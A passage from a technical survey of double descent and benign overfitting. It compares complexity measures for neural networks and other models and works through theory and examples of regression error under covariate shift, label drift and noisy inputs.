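*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates a neural network's prediction as a weighted sum of training labels by following the training step by step. A small change in the weights changes a prediction almost linearly. With squared error, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the differences between the labels and the current predictions. Each step therefore adds a weighted sum of labels and earlier predictions to the prediction. Substituting every step into the next leaves a weighted sum of labels plus a term that depends on the starting weights.

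The approximation is good when the steps are small. For a network with layers of 200 units, trained to distinguish threes from fives, it was orders of magnitude more accurate than approximating all of training with a single linear step.

Jeffares and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs and increased the width. Test error showed the usual double descent. The effective number of parameters kept rising with width on the training images, but fell on the test images past the interpolation threshold. Beyond that point, larger networks therefore fit the training images in a more complicated way, while their predictions on new images depended less on individual training labels.

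They found the same divergence in grokking, where a network's predictions on new data improve long after it has fitted the training data. In one experiment, unusually large starting weights produced very large initial predictions, which training had to undo. With ordinary starting weights, the network reached a good solution in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters.

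The method takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of the prediction for every training and test example at every step. This is probably infeasible for very large networks without further approximations.

### Curvature of the training loss

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, instead count how many parameters the data have determined. They use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss. Its eigenvalues h₁, h₂ and so on measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained weights. The effective dimensionality is

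Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant. Directions with curvature far above z add almost 1, and flat directions add almost nothing. With z = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.001, four parameters have an effective dimensionality of about 2.

This calculation requires no test data. For ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality fell along with test loss during the second descent. Among convolutional networks with low training loss, wide and shallow ones had high effective dimensionality and high test loss, and adding depth lowered both.

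Effective dimensionality has the weakness that it depends on how the network is written. The function f(x) = abx has two parameters, but only their product matters. If the true slope is 1, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give the correct function. With inputs of mean square 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the loss curves in only one direction at these settings, with curvature a² + b². This is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so with z = 1 the same function has an effective dimensionality of 0.67 or 0.99. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

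Curth and colleagues point out that in linear regression without a penalty, z has to go to zero and the sum becomes the smaller of n and p. The sum therefore stays at n throughout the second descent and cannot explain it. Wilson reports that the effective dimensionality does fall after the threshold in a linear model with many weakly informative features. This cannot happen if z is fixed and the features are unscaled, because adding a feature never makes a non-zero curvature smaller. The fall presumably depends on how the features or z are scaled as p grows.

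### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, uses volume instead of curvature. It measures the fraction of all parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this fraction shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. In an ordinary model with p parameters, the loss is bowl-shaped around a single best point. The settings within ε of the minimum loss fill a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε and whose volume is proportional to ε^(p/2), so λ = p/2, which is 1 for a model with two parameters.

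Suppose the model is again f(x) = abx, but the true function is zero. The expected loss is a²b²/2, which is small whenever either parameter is close to zero, so the low-loss settings form a cross along both axes instead of a small disc. The fractions below are for a and b between −1 and 1, with the ordinary two-feature model ax₁ + bx₂ for comparison.

| ε | abx | ax₁ + bx₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
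| 0.0000005 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

Dividing ε by 100 divides the fraction for the ordinary model by 100, so λ = 1. For abx, it divides the fraction by about 7. The exact fraction is δ(1 + ln(1/δ)) with δ = √(2ε), which shrinks as the square root of ε apart from the logarithm, so λ = 1/2 and the two parameters count as one.

If the model contains the true function, the expected excess loss of Bayesian predictions approaches λ/n as n grows. With 1,000 samples, λ/n is 0.0005 for abx and 0.001 for the ordinary model. Rescaling the model's parameters changes the Hessian measure but not λ. However, λ describes a fixed model as n grows, whereas double descent happens when n and p are similar. For isotropic regression, λ is p/2 on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't predict the peak.

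### File size and guaranteed error

Compression bounds give a guarantee instead of a count. Suppose a trained classifier fits into a file of C bits, in a format chosen before anyone saw the data. In the form that Wilson gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a network that makes no training errors and fits in a file of 3,200 bits (400 bytes) has a guaranteed test error of at most 15%. At 32,000 bits, the limit is 47%. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments, stored with 32 bits for each of its 1.6 million weights, would have a limit of about 1,900%, which is useless because error cannot exceed 100%.

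The same formula gives different limits for true and random labels. By a counting argument, almost every list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to store, so a network that reproduces them needs a file of at least about that size. The limit is then above 100%, which is appropriate because the network has learned nothing.

PAC-Bayes bounds refine the idea. If many settings near the trained weights predict about equally well, the weights don't need to be stored precisely. The bound replaces the file size with a measure of how far the distribution over these good settings departs from one chosen before training. Wilson cites a PAC-Bayes bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

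These results hold only for test data from the same source as the training data. They also set only an upper limit on error, so a model with a large file may still predict well.

### A flexible model with a soft preference

Wilson uses these bounds to argue that benign overfitting and double descent are neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks. A soft inductive bias favors some functions without ruling any out, unlike a hard restriction such as limiting a polynomial to a low degree, which excludes functions with sharp bends. If the model is flexible enough to fit the data and the fit it favors is compressible, the bound guarantees a low test error regardless of how many other functions the model could represent.

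His examples come from outside deep learning. A 150th-order polynomial, with the same kind of penalty as his 15th-order one, describes simple and complicated curves reasonably well and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that can correspond to infinitely many features, reproduces the result of Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly altered CIFAR-10 labels. It fits every label, and its predictions get steadily worse as more labels are wrong.

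The same idea applies to architecture. Convolutional networks have a hard restriction on their weights that makes them treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the image. In work that Wilson cites, networks with only a preference for a symmetry often did as well as networks restricted to it on data with the exact symmetry, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

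Wilson explains double descent by arguing that widening a network past the threshold increases the volume of flat, compressible solutions faster than that of other solutions, so training is more likely to find one. As evidence that the optimiser is not responsible, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until some fit the data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. He writes that it is still an open question why larger networks should favour compressible solutions.

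The examples are strong evidence that networks are not unique. The explanation is less complete, because a soft preference helps only if it suits the target. The minimum-norm fit with Chebyshev polynomials also came from a flexible model with a soft preference, but it collapsed towards zero between the data points. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection applies here too, since it is still unexplained why real data tend to fit the functions that are simple for a given model.

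### A measure that keeps the second descent

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that Curth and colleagues measured the wrong thing. A model's expressivity is different from the complexity of the one function that training selected. A very flexible model with a heavy penalty can produce a flat line. Their own measure uses only the features:

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the feature vectors of two inputs)

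The complexity is 0 if all inputs have parallel features, because the model has to treat them alike, and 1 if the features are at right angles, because the prediction for one input then puts no constraint on the others. For five nearest neighbours among 100 examples, it is 1 − 4/99, or 0.96. For isotropic linear features it is 1 − 1/p, which rises from 0.98 at p = 50 to 0.995 at p = 200 with no abrupt change at the threshold.

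In networks and boosted trees, the features change during training. Allerbo and Schön average the complexity over the training steps and give more weight to steps that reduce the loss more.

Allerbo and Schön then repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues and added one with boosted trees. For random Fourier features and random forests, complexity rose along the original axis, and test error still had a second descent when plotted against complexity. For neural networks and boosted trees, test error had no second descent against complexity, because the largest models were less complex than some smaller ones. In one network experiment, on the digits, Belkin and colleagues had started each small network from the trained weights of a slightly smaller one but the large networks from random weights, and the second descent began exactly where this procedure changed. On photographs of cats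 and dogs, however, Allerbo and Schön started every network from random weights and still found double descent in the number of hidden units.

The network results depend on the rule for averaging over training steps, which is reasonable but not the only possible one. They also come from small experiments, with 1,000 training images and a complexity estimate based on 20 of them.

Allerbo and Schön also argue that Curth and colleagues' measure could never have shown double descent. If the labels are pure noise of variance σ², the expected test error is exactly

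σ²(1 + effective parameters/n)

so plotting error against effective parameters means plotting it against itself. When the labels contain a signal, the two are no longer the same, as the models with 50 and 200 features demonstrate. But near the threshold almost all the error comes from noise, so there the effective number has to peak with the error. The folding of the peak is therefore mostly guaranteed in advance. The finding that averaging trees or widening a network lowers the effective number on new inputs does not depend on the choice of axis.

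Much of this dispute is about what "complexity" should mean. Adding trees to a forest raises Allerbo and Schön's measure, because the forest can represent more, but lowers that of Curth and colleagues, because each prediction depends less on any single label. The error of a minimum-norm regression does fall, rise and fall again as features are added, and plotting it against a different measure of complexity doesn't change any model's error. The re-analysis does refute the inference that a model with more parameters must make more complicated predictions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, by two of the researchers behind the effective count, lists that measure among the lasting benefits of studying a phenomenon that rarely matters in practice.

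### One fitted model or an average of many

In Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, the peak depends on how people turn a model class into predictions. They measure test loss by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The excess over the best possible loss is at most the sum of four terms:

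- the effect of the true rule lying outside the model class;
- the worst-case cost, even for the best possible predictor, of not knowing the parameters in advance;
- the extra cost of using a particular Bayesian prior;
- the gap between using the single best-fitting model and averaging over all plausible ones.

The second term never falls as the model class grows, so it cannot produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last term does. To test this, they trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The first term is then zero, because a network can represent the true rule by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10. That prediction has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303.

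Near the threshold, at a width setting of 14, ordinary trained networks had an average loss of 8.659, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.0002 for the correct label. An average over eight chains of networks, sampled by adding noise to gradient descent, had a loss of 2.303. The single networks made different confident errors, and averaging them made the predictions less confident. With 20% random labels, the loss of the average again had no pronounced peak.

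Ordinary networks can also be averaged without the special sampling. With 20% random labels, the error rate of averages of 32 or more networks had no peak, but with entirely random labels, an average of 16 still had a peak. This fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that voting among five networks helped most near the threshold.

Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the second or third term, and one cannot tell from an upper bound on the total which term causes the peak. Their sampling only approximates a true Bayesian average. They also note that existing theories of complexity, including singular learning theory, have not directly explained double descent in full generality.

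### What the measures predict before testing

The measures disagree even about isotropic linear regression, where the exact error is known.

| Measure | Calculated from | As p grows past n | Use before test labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters (Curth and colleagues) | weights on training labels, at test inputs | falls | estimates how much label noise adds to the error |
| Effective dimensionality (Maddox and colleagues) | curvature of the training loss | stays at n without a penalty | compares similar networks with low training loss |
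| Learning coefficient | volume of near-optimal settings | rises as p/2 | gives the error of Bayesian predictions for large n |
| Compressed size | file size and training error | depends on the format | sets an upper limit on the error |
| Feature similarity (Allerbo and Schön) | features of the inputs | rises towards 1 | compares fixed-feature models before training |

Cheng and Spiegel's gap is not in the table because measuring it requires test labels. Feature similarity is available earliest, but for isotropic features it does not depend on n and so cannot locate the peak. The effective number of parameters locates the peak but does not measure lost signal. Both measures can be recalculated for test inputs from a new source. In linear regression without a constant term, doubling every feature of the test inputs doubles the weights that predictions place on the training labels, which quadruples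 the effective number. The model with 1,000 features would go from 11 effective parameters to 44 without any change to its fitted weights. Feature similarity would stay the same because it depends only on the angles between feature vectors.

Jeffares and colleagues found a related effect when they compared neural networks with boosted trees on housing data. Both methods build their predictions from weighted sums of the training errors. A tree's weights are never negative and always sum to 1, even for a very unusual house, whereas a network's weights have no such limit. As the researchers put more houses far from the average in the test set, the network's largest weights grew relative to those on the training data, and its error rose faster than the trees' error.

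## Random-feature regression when the inputs shift

Older theory suggests that large models should perform poorly when the test data shift. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on a classifier's error when the test data come from a new source. As Aaronson, Lee and Li explain in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), the bound adds a discrepancy term to the training error, which measures how well functions from the model class can distinguish training inputs from test inputs. The bound also rises with the class's VC dimension, so the guarantee is weaker for larger networks.

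The guarantee is uninformative for large networks. A network with over a million weights has a VC dimension far above the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so the bound exceeds 100% even before any shift. The discrepancy term is also too pessimistic. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog and yellow in every test photograph. Some function in the class reads only that pixel and separates the two sources perfectly, so the discrepancy is as large as it can be. But one pixel would probably not stop a good network from recognising cats. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that practitioners repeatedly find that larger networks do better on shifted data. A bound above 100% is consistent with this finding but cannot explain it.

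### Separating the inputs from the features

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated the error exactly for a simple model. Each input consists of d jointly Gaussian numbers. The label is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise of variance σ², and the true weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. They fitted a random-feature model with p features to n samples.

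In this analysis, the input dimension d, the number of samples n and the number of features p grow together at fixed ratios. In plain linear regression the inputs are the features, so increasing p also changes the problem. In random-feature regression, p can grow while the data stay the same, so d/n describes the problem and p/n describes the model.

In this limit, the model can learn only the linear part of any rule. The non-linear part of the random features acts like extra noise in the inputs, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Its strength, ω, depends on the activation function and is 1 − 2/π (about 0.36) for ReLU units and inputs with an average variance of 1.

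### Which shifts are harder

Training inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and a covariate shift changes these variances. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if the total variance does not fall and the ratio of test variance to training variance never rises from low-variance training directions to high-variance ones. Hard shifts therefore put more of the test variance in directions where the training inputs varied little. A shift is easy if the total variance does not rise and the ratio never falls over the same ordering of directions.

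Linear regression with fewer inputs than samples shows why weak directions matter. Its error, leaving out noise in the test labels, is

σ² × d/(n − d) × average of (test variance / training variance)

when d and n are large. Suppose a third of the directions have a training variance of 2 and the rest have ½, so the average is 1. If every test variance is 1, the average ratio is ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × 2 = 1.5. The error rises by half, although the total variance has not changed. If the strong variances instead rise to 8/3 and the weak ones fall to 1/6, the error falls by a third. Training determines the weights poorly in directions where the inputs barely vary, and a hard shift tests the model there.

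For random features, a harder shift also means a higher error if the total variance stays the same and σ² is at most ω. With noisier labels and almost no ridge penalty, an easy shift can produce a higher error than a hard one. Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked, because one is harder in some directions and easier in others. Tripuraneni and colleagues constructed such a pair with four groups of directions, and the number of random features determined which shift gave the higher error.

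### More features and the straight line

With no ridge penalty and a shift that preserves the total variance, adding random features past the interpolation threshold never raises the error on shifted data or widens the difference between the errors on harder and easier test data. Tripuraneni and colleagues' formulas give the following errors for ReLU features, d/n = 0.5, σ² = 0.1 and the training variances of 2 and ½. In the shifted test data, every variance is 1. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1 on both test sets.

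| p/n | Error, unshifted | Error, shifted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.322 | 1.545 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.508 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.249 | 0.064 |
| infinite | 0.109 | 0.162 | 0.053 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues describe the shrinking difference between the two errors as greater robustness, but in this example the ratio of the errors rises from 1.17 at p/n = 1.25 to 1.49 with infinitely many features. Larger models have lower error on the shifted data, but the shift increases their error by a larger percentage.

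The two errors also lie exactly on a straight line. The proof comes down to how p enters the formulas:

1. One equation determines how much of the signal the fit recovers in each direction. It contains p only through the smaller of 1 and p/n, which stays at 1 once p exceeds n.
2. Past the threshold, the bias therefore stops changing. The error on a given test distribution is A + B/(γ − 1), where γ = p/n and neither A nor B depends on p.
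3. The shifted test data have their own constants, A′ and B′, but the same factor 1/(γ − 1). Eliminating this factor gives

shifted error = (A′ − A × B′/B) + (B′/B) × unshifted error

In the example, A = 0.109, B = 0.303, A′ = 0.162 and B′ = 0.346, so the slope is 1.14 and the intercept is 0.04. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. A later section describes similar straight lines for image classifiers.

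Models below the threshold do not follow the line, because the first step no longer holds. A model with almost no features predicts roughly zero for every input, so both of its errors are close to 1, whereas the line would give a shifted error of 1.18. With a small ridge penalty, the points past the threshold deviate only slightly from the line.

### Choosing the ridge penalty

A penalty that suits the training source may not suit the test source. When Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned the penalty at each model size on data from the shifted source, the peak disappeared and the shifted error never rose as features were added. When they tuned it on data from the training source instead, the error still peaked if the shift was hard enough, but no longer at the interpolation threshold. Under-parameterised models needed a much larger penalty for hard shifts than for unshifted data, while above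 the threshold the two penalties were similar.

With infinitely many features, the best penalty is the same for every shift that preserves the total variance. It is proportional to σ² − ω, because the features already act as a penalty of ω. In the example, the best penalty is negative, and using it lowers the unshifted error from 0.109 to 0.079 and the shifted error from 0.162 to 0.116.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. If the true weights have no preferred direction, the best penalty depends only on the noise, the signal strength and p/n, so it can be tuned on unshifted data.

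Real signals usually favour some directions, and then the shift matters. With isotropic training features, the best penalty is always positive without a shift, but it can become negative when p exceeds n, the noise is low and the test inputs vary more than average along the true weights. Such a shift increases the error caused by shrinkage in a minimum-norm fit, and a negative penalty reduces that error by reversing some of the shrinkage. In the paper's regression predicting the value of a handwritten digit, the best penalty was 1.03 when the test set contained all digits, 0.00 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours.

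If the penalty is tuned for the shifted data, the error of linear ridge regression never falls as p/n rises, whatever the shift. In linear regression, a higher p/n means fewer samples for each unknown weight, so this means that additional samples never increase the error. This is consistent with the benefit of extra random features, because adding them doesn't change the number of unknown true weights.

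### Stored noise in the weak directions

In the earlier example of benign overfitting, the minimum-norm fit stored the label noise in 10,000 weak directions, where it did little harm. The noise does more harm if the test inputs vary more in those directions than the training inputs did.

Suppose the inputs have k strong directions and m weak ones, and a shift multiplies the strong variances by α and the weak ones by ρ. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove that for covariances that permit benign overfitting, the noise adds an error of roughly

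σ²(αk/n + ρn/m)

if the weak directions all have the same variance. (In general, an effective rank replaces m.) The second term comes from a short calculation. If v is the training variance of each weak direction, each weak weight picks up noise of variance about σ²n/(m²v). A test input multiplies that weight by a number of variance ρv, and the m contributions add up to σ²ρn/m.

The table gives this error for n = 100, σ² = 1, k = 5 and α = 1. The total variance of the weak directions stays the same as m grows, so they do not absorb more of the signal.

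| Weak directions, m | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.060 |

Having ten times as many weak directions offsets a tenfold increase in their test variance, but it doesn't reduce the error from a shift in the strong directions. If α is 10, the strong directions add 0.5 to the error however large m is.

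The same shift can lower one model's error and raise another's. Mallinar and colleagues simulated regression on 60 samples with ten strong directions, using a shift that doubled the variances of the strong directions and cut those of the weak ones to a tenth. By the formula, this shift adds 10/60 to the error and removes 54/m, so it should lower the error when m is below 324 and raise it when m is above 324. The simulations also had a crossover. The errors with and without the shift both fell as the number of directions grew, so the larger models were still more accurate on the shifted data, even though the shift raised their error and lowered that of the smaller models.

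### Wider models and ensembles

Hao and colleagues studied a stronger kind of shift in models with ReLU random features. The inputs again have a few strong directions and many weak ones, but each test input also receives a random displacement independent of the input. As the training set grows, the in-distribution excess error goes to zero, but the excess error on shifted data stays above a fixed level for the worst displacement they allow.

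In Mallinar and colleagues' formula, the noise error does not vanish if ρ grows as fast as m/n. Hao and colleagues' assumptions allow this because they limit the displacement in every weak direction only by the largest of the weak variances. The variance in the weakest directions can therefore grow by a very large factor.

Additional random features reduce the error on shifted data, but only part of it. The upper bound on this error includes the term

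σ²τ(d/p + 1)

where τ is the strength of the shift. Going from p = d features to p = 10d lowers the bracket from 2 to 1.1, and no number of features lowers it below 1. Another term depends on how steeply the true rule changes with the input, and p does not affect it at all.

An ensemble can replace some of the extra width. Averaging K models, each with its own random features, removes roughly a fraction 1 − 1/K of the error that depends on d/p. Averaging ten models with d features each therefore reduces error about as much as using one model with 10d features. If the models are already very wide, this part of the error is close to zero, so averaging helps little.

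Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 40 samples and 40 input dimensions. Their theorem assumes at least n⁴ input dimensions for n samples, which is 2.56 million for 40 samples. The simulations therefore suggest that the effect extends well beyond the theorem's conditions.

The displacement must not depend on the training data. An adversary who knows the fitted weights can choose a displacement that lines up with the stored noise. Hao and colleagues cite a proof that over-parameterisation makes this worse.

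They also measured how natural shifts change the variances of image features by comparing photographs with clip art, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. Several of the largest variances changed noticeably. If these changes occur in the strong directions, adding more weak directions will not help. The comparison cannot show whether they do, because it matches variances by rank, and the directions may differ between photographs and drawings.

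### Gaussian inputs, linear rules and trained networks

These results rely on assumptions that real data and networks often violate. One is that the shift preserves the scale of the inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example where it doesn't, using the activation function x·exp(−x²) and test inputs with a quarter of the training variance. This function flattens and then declines for large inputs, so the smaller test inputs get a stronger linear response than the training inputs. The model therefore overestimates the signal, and with a fixed ridge penalty its error can rise as features are added past the threshold. Tuning the penalty on shifted data removed the rise. ReLU avoids this problem because doubling an input doubles the unit's output.

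The restriction to linear rules is harder to assess. When d, n and p grow in proportion, a random-feature model has too few samples to learn anything but a linear rule, so the theory cannot describe a large network that succeeds by learning a complicated one. The theory also keeps the hidden units fixed, although they change during training in a real network.

Mallinar and colleagues tested trained three-layer, fully connected ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were samples, the networks responded to shifts much as minimum-norm regression does. With fewer dimensions than samples, they did not, and even shifts that the linear theory classes as beneficial raised the error. The hidden width made no qualitative difference in either case.

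This limits what the linear theory can explain about image networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. A network trained on all of them is over-parameterised, but its input dimension is much smaller than the number of images. Linear regression is over-parameterised only when the input dimension exceeds the number of samples. Random-feature models don't have this restriction, and extra features help them when d is half of n, but Mallinar and colleagues' experiments show no sign that extra width has the same effect in trained networks.

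The theory also considers one test distribution at a time. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave open how size affects the worst error over several groups.

### When the labelling rule drifts

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to outputs stays the same, so a model that learns the rule better also does better on the new data. This no longer holds if the rule changes.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, give exact formulas for isotropic Gaussian features. Let r² be the sum of squared true weights in the test data and δ² the squared distance between the training and test weights. If the model sees no samples from the new source, their formulas give an excess error of about

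(1 − 1/γ)r² + δ²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1)

for γ above 1. Suppose n = 100, σ² = 1, the squared training weights sum to 5, and every weight halves before the test. Then r² and δ² are both 1.25. With 200 features the error is 2.25, compared with 1.25 for always predicting zero. With 1,000 features it is 1.36. The larger model suffers less from the drift, but only because it has learned less of the old rule.

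Random-feature models can behave in the opposite way. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) compared ridge regression on random features with a forecast of zero for predicting financial returns. The link between economic indicators and returns changes over time, and models rarely explain more than 5% of the variation. If the signal is weaker in the test period than in training, this drift changes the model's error relative to the zero forecast. The change grows with the number of random features, in contrast to Tripuraneni and colleagues' result for covariate shift. A likely reason is that additional random features help the model learn the old rule more fully, whereas additional isotropic features in linear regression dilute it.

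Laguerre's remedy is a stronger ridge penalty. He derives a minimum penalty below which the model cannot beat the zero forecast at any signal strength. Above this minimum, the model beats that forecast only if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and drift raises the required strength. An investor who expects the signal to weaken should therefore choose a larger penalty than they would based on the training data alone.

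### How many features a model uses

Aaronson and colleagues approach the problem through the number of input features a classifier uses. In the red-pixel example, two rules fit the training photographs equally well. The first uses only the animal to tell cats from dogs. The second does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the two answers when it is yellow, so it fails on every test photograph. A network could represent either rule, but the second depends on one more feature, so a learning method biased towards rules that use fewer features would reject it.

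Their theorem concerns classifiers that use at most k of d input features. If the true rule is also of this kind, then with high probability every such classifier that fits

n ≈ (v + k log d)/ε

training samples has an error of at most ε, apart from constants and further logarithms. Here v is the VC dimension of the allowed rules on any k features. The guarantee holds for every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that the classifier and the true rule use. The other features can change arbitrarily. Searching for the right features is cheap, because with k = 5 the term k log d only doubles, from about 35 to 69, when d rises from a thousand to a million.

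The distributions must match on the features the classifier uses as well as those the true rule uses. Under the swapping rule, for example, the pixel changes the classifier's answer even though it has no effect on the true label.

Sparsity, like other measures of simplicity, depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Rotating the data can turn a rule about one feature into a rule about all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version for rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few coordinates. This version holds for any choice of coordinates, but the explicit sample sizes they derive for it grow in proportion to d rather than log d.

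The theorem doesn't remove the old difficulty with large networks, because v alone may exceed the number of samples if the rules on k features come from a network with millions of weights. It also doesn't show that ordinary training finds sparse rules. Minimum-norm regression generally doesn't find them, because it spreads its weights over every available direction.

This spreading increases error when the inputs shift. In the example with five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, regression on the strong features alone keeps the same error when the weak variances rise a hundredfold, while the noise error of the minimum-norm fit rises above 1. The five-feature model has this advantage because someone already knew which features carried the signal. A classifier that used only the background of a photograph would also use few features, but it would fail when the backgrounds changed.

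## Regression and denoising with noisy inputs

In the covariate shift examples, the model received accurate inputs. But cameras, sensors and surveys often record inputs with random errors, which affect a fitted model differently from label errors.

### Why input noise shrinks the slope

Suppose the true rule is y = x, the values of x have mean zero and variance 4, and an instrument adds a random error of variance 1 to each reading. The labels are exact. As the sample grows, a regression of y on the readings gives a slope that approaches

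4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

Label errors push the slope up in some samples and down in others, so they cancel with enough data. Input errors always pull it towards zero, and more data does not help. The expected squared training error explains why. For a slope w, true inputs x₁ to xₙ and input noise of variance η², it is

(1 − w)²(x₁² + … + xₙ²) + nη²w²

The last term is a ridge penalty of strength nη², which the noise has added without anyone choosing it.

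If new readings are equally noisy, the smaller slope is the right one, with an expected squared error of 0.8 compared with 1 for a slope of 1. On exact readings, however, the smaller slope has an error of 0.16, while a slope of 1 has none.

### A linear denoiser

In *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023) extend this calculation to many dimensions. In their main example, a linear model is trained to recover a clean image from a noisy one. The n clean training images have d numbers each but lie in a subspace of r dimensions, because real images vary mostly along a few directions. Each output number has its own d weights, so the feature-to-sample ratio γ is d/n, which stays fixed as n and d grow. They take the smallest-norm denoiser among those with the lowest training error. The test images can come from any source,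 as long as they lie in the same subspace.

Scale the training noise so that its average squared length is 1 per image, and let τ² be the same quantity for the test noise. For each direction i of the subspace, let sᵢ be the sum of squares of the clean training images along it, and mᵢ the mean square of the clean test images. Apart from small remainders, the test error is

- Σ mᵢ/(γsᵢ + 1)² + (τ²/d) · γ²/(1 − γ) · Σ sᵢ(sᵢ + 1)/(γsᵢ + 1)² for γ below 1
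- Σ mᵢ/(sᵢ + 1)² + (τ²/d) · γ/(γ − 1) · Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + 1) for γ above 1

In both cases, the first term is the bias, the part of the clean image that the denoiser loses through shrinkage. The second is the variance, the test noise that passes through the weights into the output. When the training signal is strong, the variance is about rτ²/d times a multiplier, which is 1/(1 − γ) below the threshold and γ/(γ − 1) above it. Here rτ²/d is the noise inside the subspace, which even a very good linear denoiser lets through. The multiplier is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9, 11 at γ = 1.1 and 2 again at γ = 2.

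The error therefore peaks at γ = 1, where there are as many images as dimensions. Input noise acts as a penalty on average, but a single draw penalises some directions more than others. Near γ = 1, some directions contain almost no noise, so the weights can become very large along them. Choosing the best amount of training noise at each γ does not remove the peak, whereas the tuned ridge penalty of Nakkiran and colleagues removed it for noisy labels.

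The test source affects only the bias, through mᵢ. If sᵢ grows in proportion to n, the bias shrinks as 1/n² and the variance only as 1/n, so with enough data the source of the test images hardly matters. But if the labelling rule also shifts, that adds an error that no amount of training data from the old source can remove.

Kausik and colleagues trained denoisers on CIFAR images and tested them on 2,500 images each from CIFAR, STL10 (another collection of photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). They first projected all images onto the 25, 50, 100 or 150 main directions of the training data. Over at least 200 trials, the formulas matched the measured errors to within 1% on average. The projection guarantees that the data are low-rank, as the theory assumes, so the experiment mainly tests the rest of the theory. Without the projection, the predictions were noticeably inaccurate, though the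 curves kept their shape.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An over-parameterised denoiser fits its particular draw of training noise. To measure the harm, Kausik and colleagues compare it with the denoiser that minimises the error on the same training images averaged over all possible draws of noise. Both denoisers' errors go to zero as n and d grow, so the comparison uses the difference divided by the second denoiser's error. Overfitting is benign if this relative excess goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive number, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

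The relative excess converges to γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it. These expressions match the label-noise terms for isotropic regression with σ² = 1. Overfitting is therefore tempered at any fixed γ above 1. It doubles the error at γ = 2 and becomes benign only as γ tends to infinity.

The over-parameterised result assumes that the total squared size of the clean training images grows more slowly than n, so the average image must shrink relative to the noise. If the images keep a constant size, the remainder in the formula can be as large as the error itself, and the relative excess may rise by a constant. Kausik and colleagues believe this is an artefact of their proof.

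In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Li and Sonthalia (2025) cover signals of constant size for data with one signal direction. They classify overfitting by the excess error itself as d/n grows. If the labels depend only on the signal, and signal and noise have the same total size, overfitting is benign when the noise per coordinate vanishes and tempered when it stays fixed. This is consistent with an artefact, but the relative excess could still be positive, so the result does not settle the question.

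They also found catastrophic overfitting in cases where the labels depend on the whole recorded input. Suppose d/n is 100 and the input's variance is 100 times as large along the signal direction as along any other. The other directions together act like a penalty that halves the fitted slope. The resulting error is a quarter of the signal's variance, or 25 times the variance along any other direction. This error grows without limit if d/n and the signal's variance grow together. If the signal is much stronger, the slope shrinks little and overfitting can be benign.

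### When more noisy copies help

Data augmentation can add fresh noise to the same images, and the formulas still apply because they do not require independent images. Starting with 1,000 images of 3,072 numbers, the variance multiplier for a strong signal is:

| Noisy copies of each image | n | γ | Variance multiplier |
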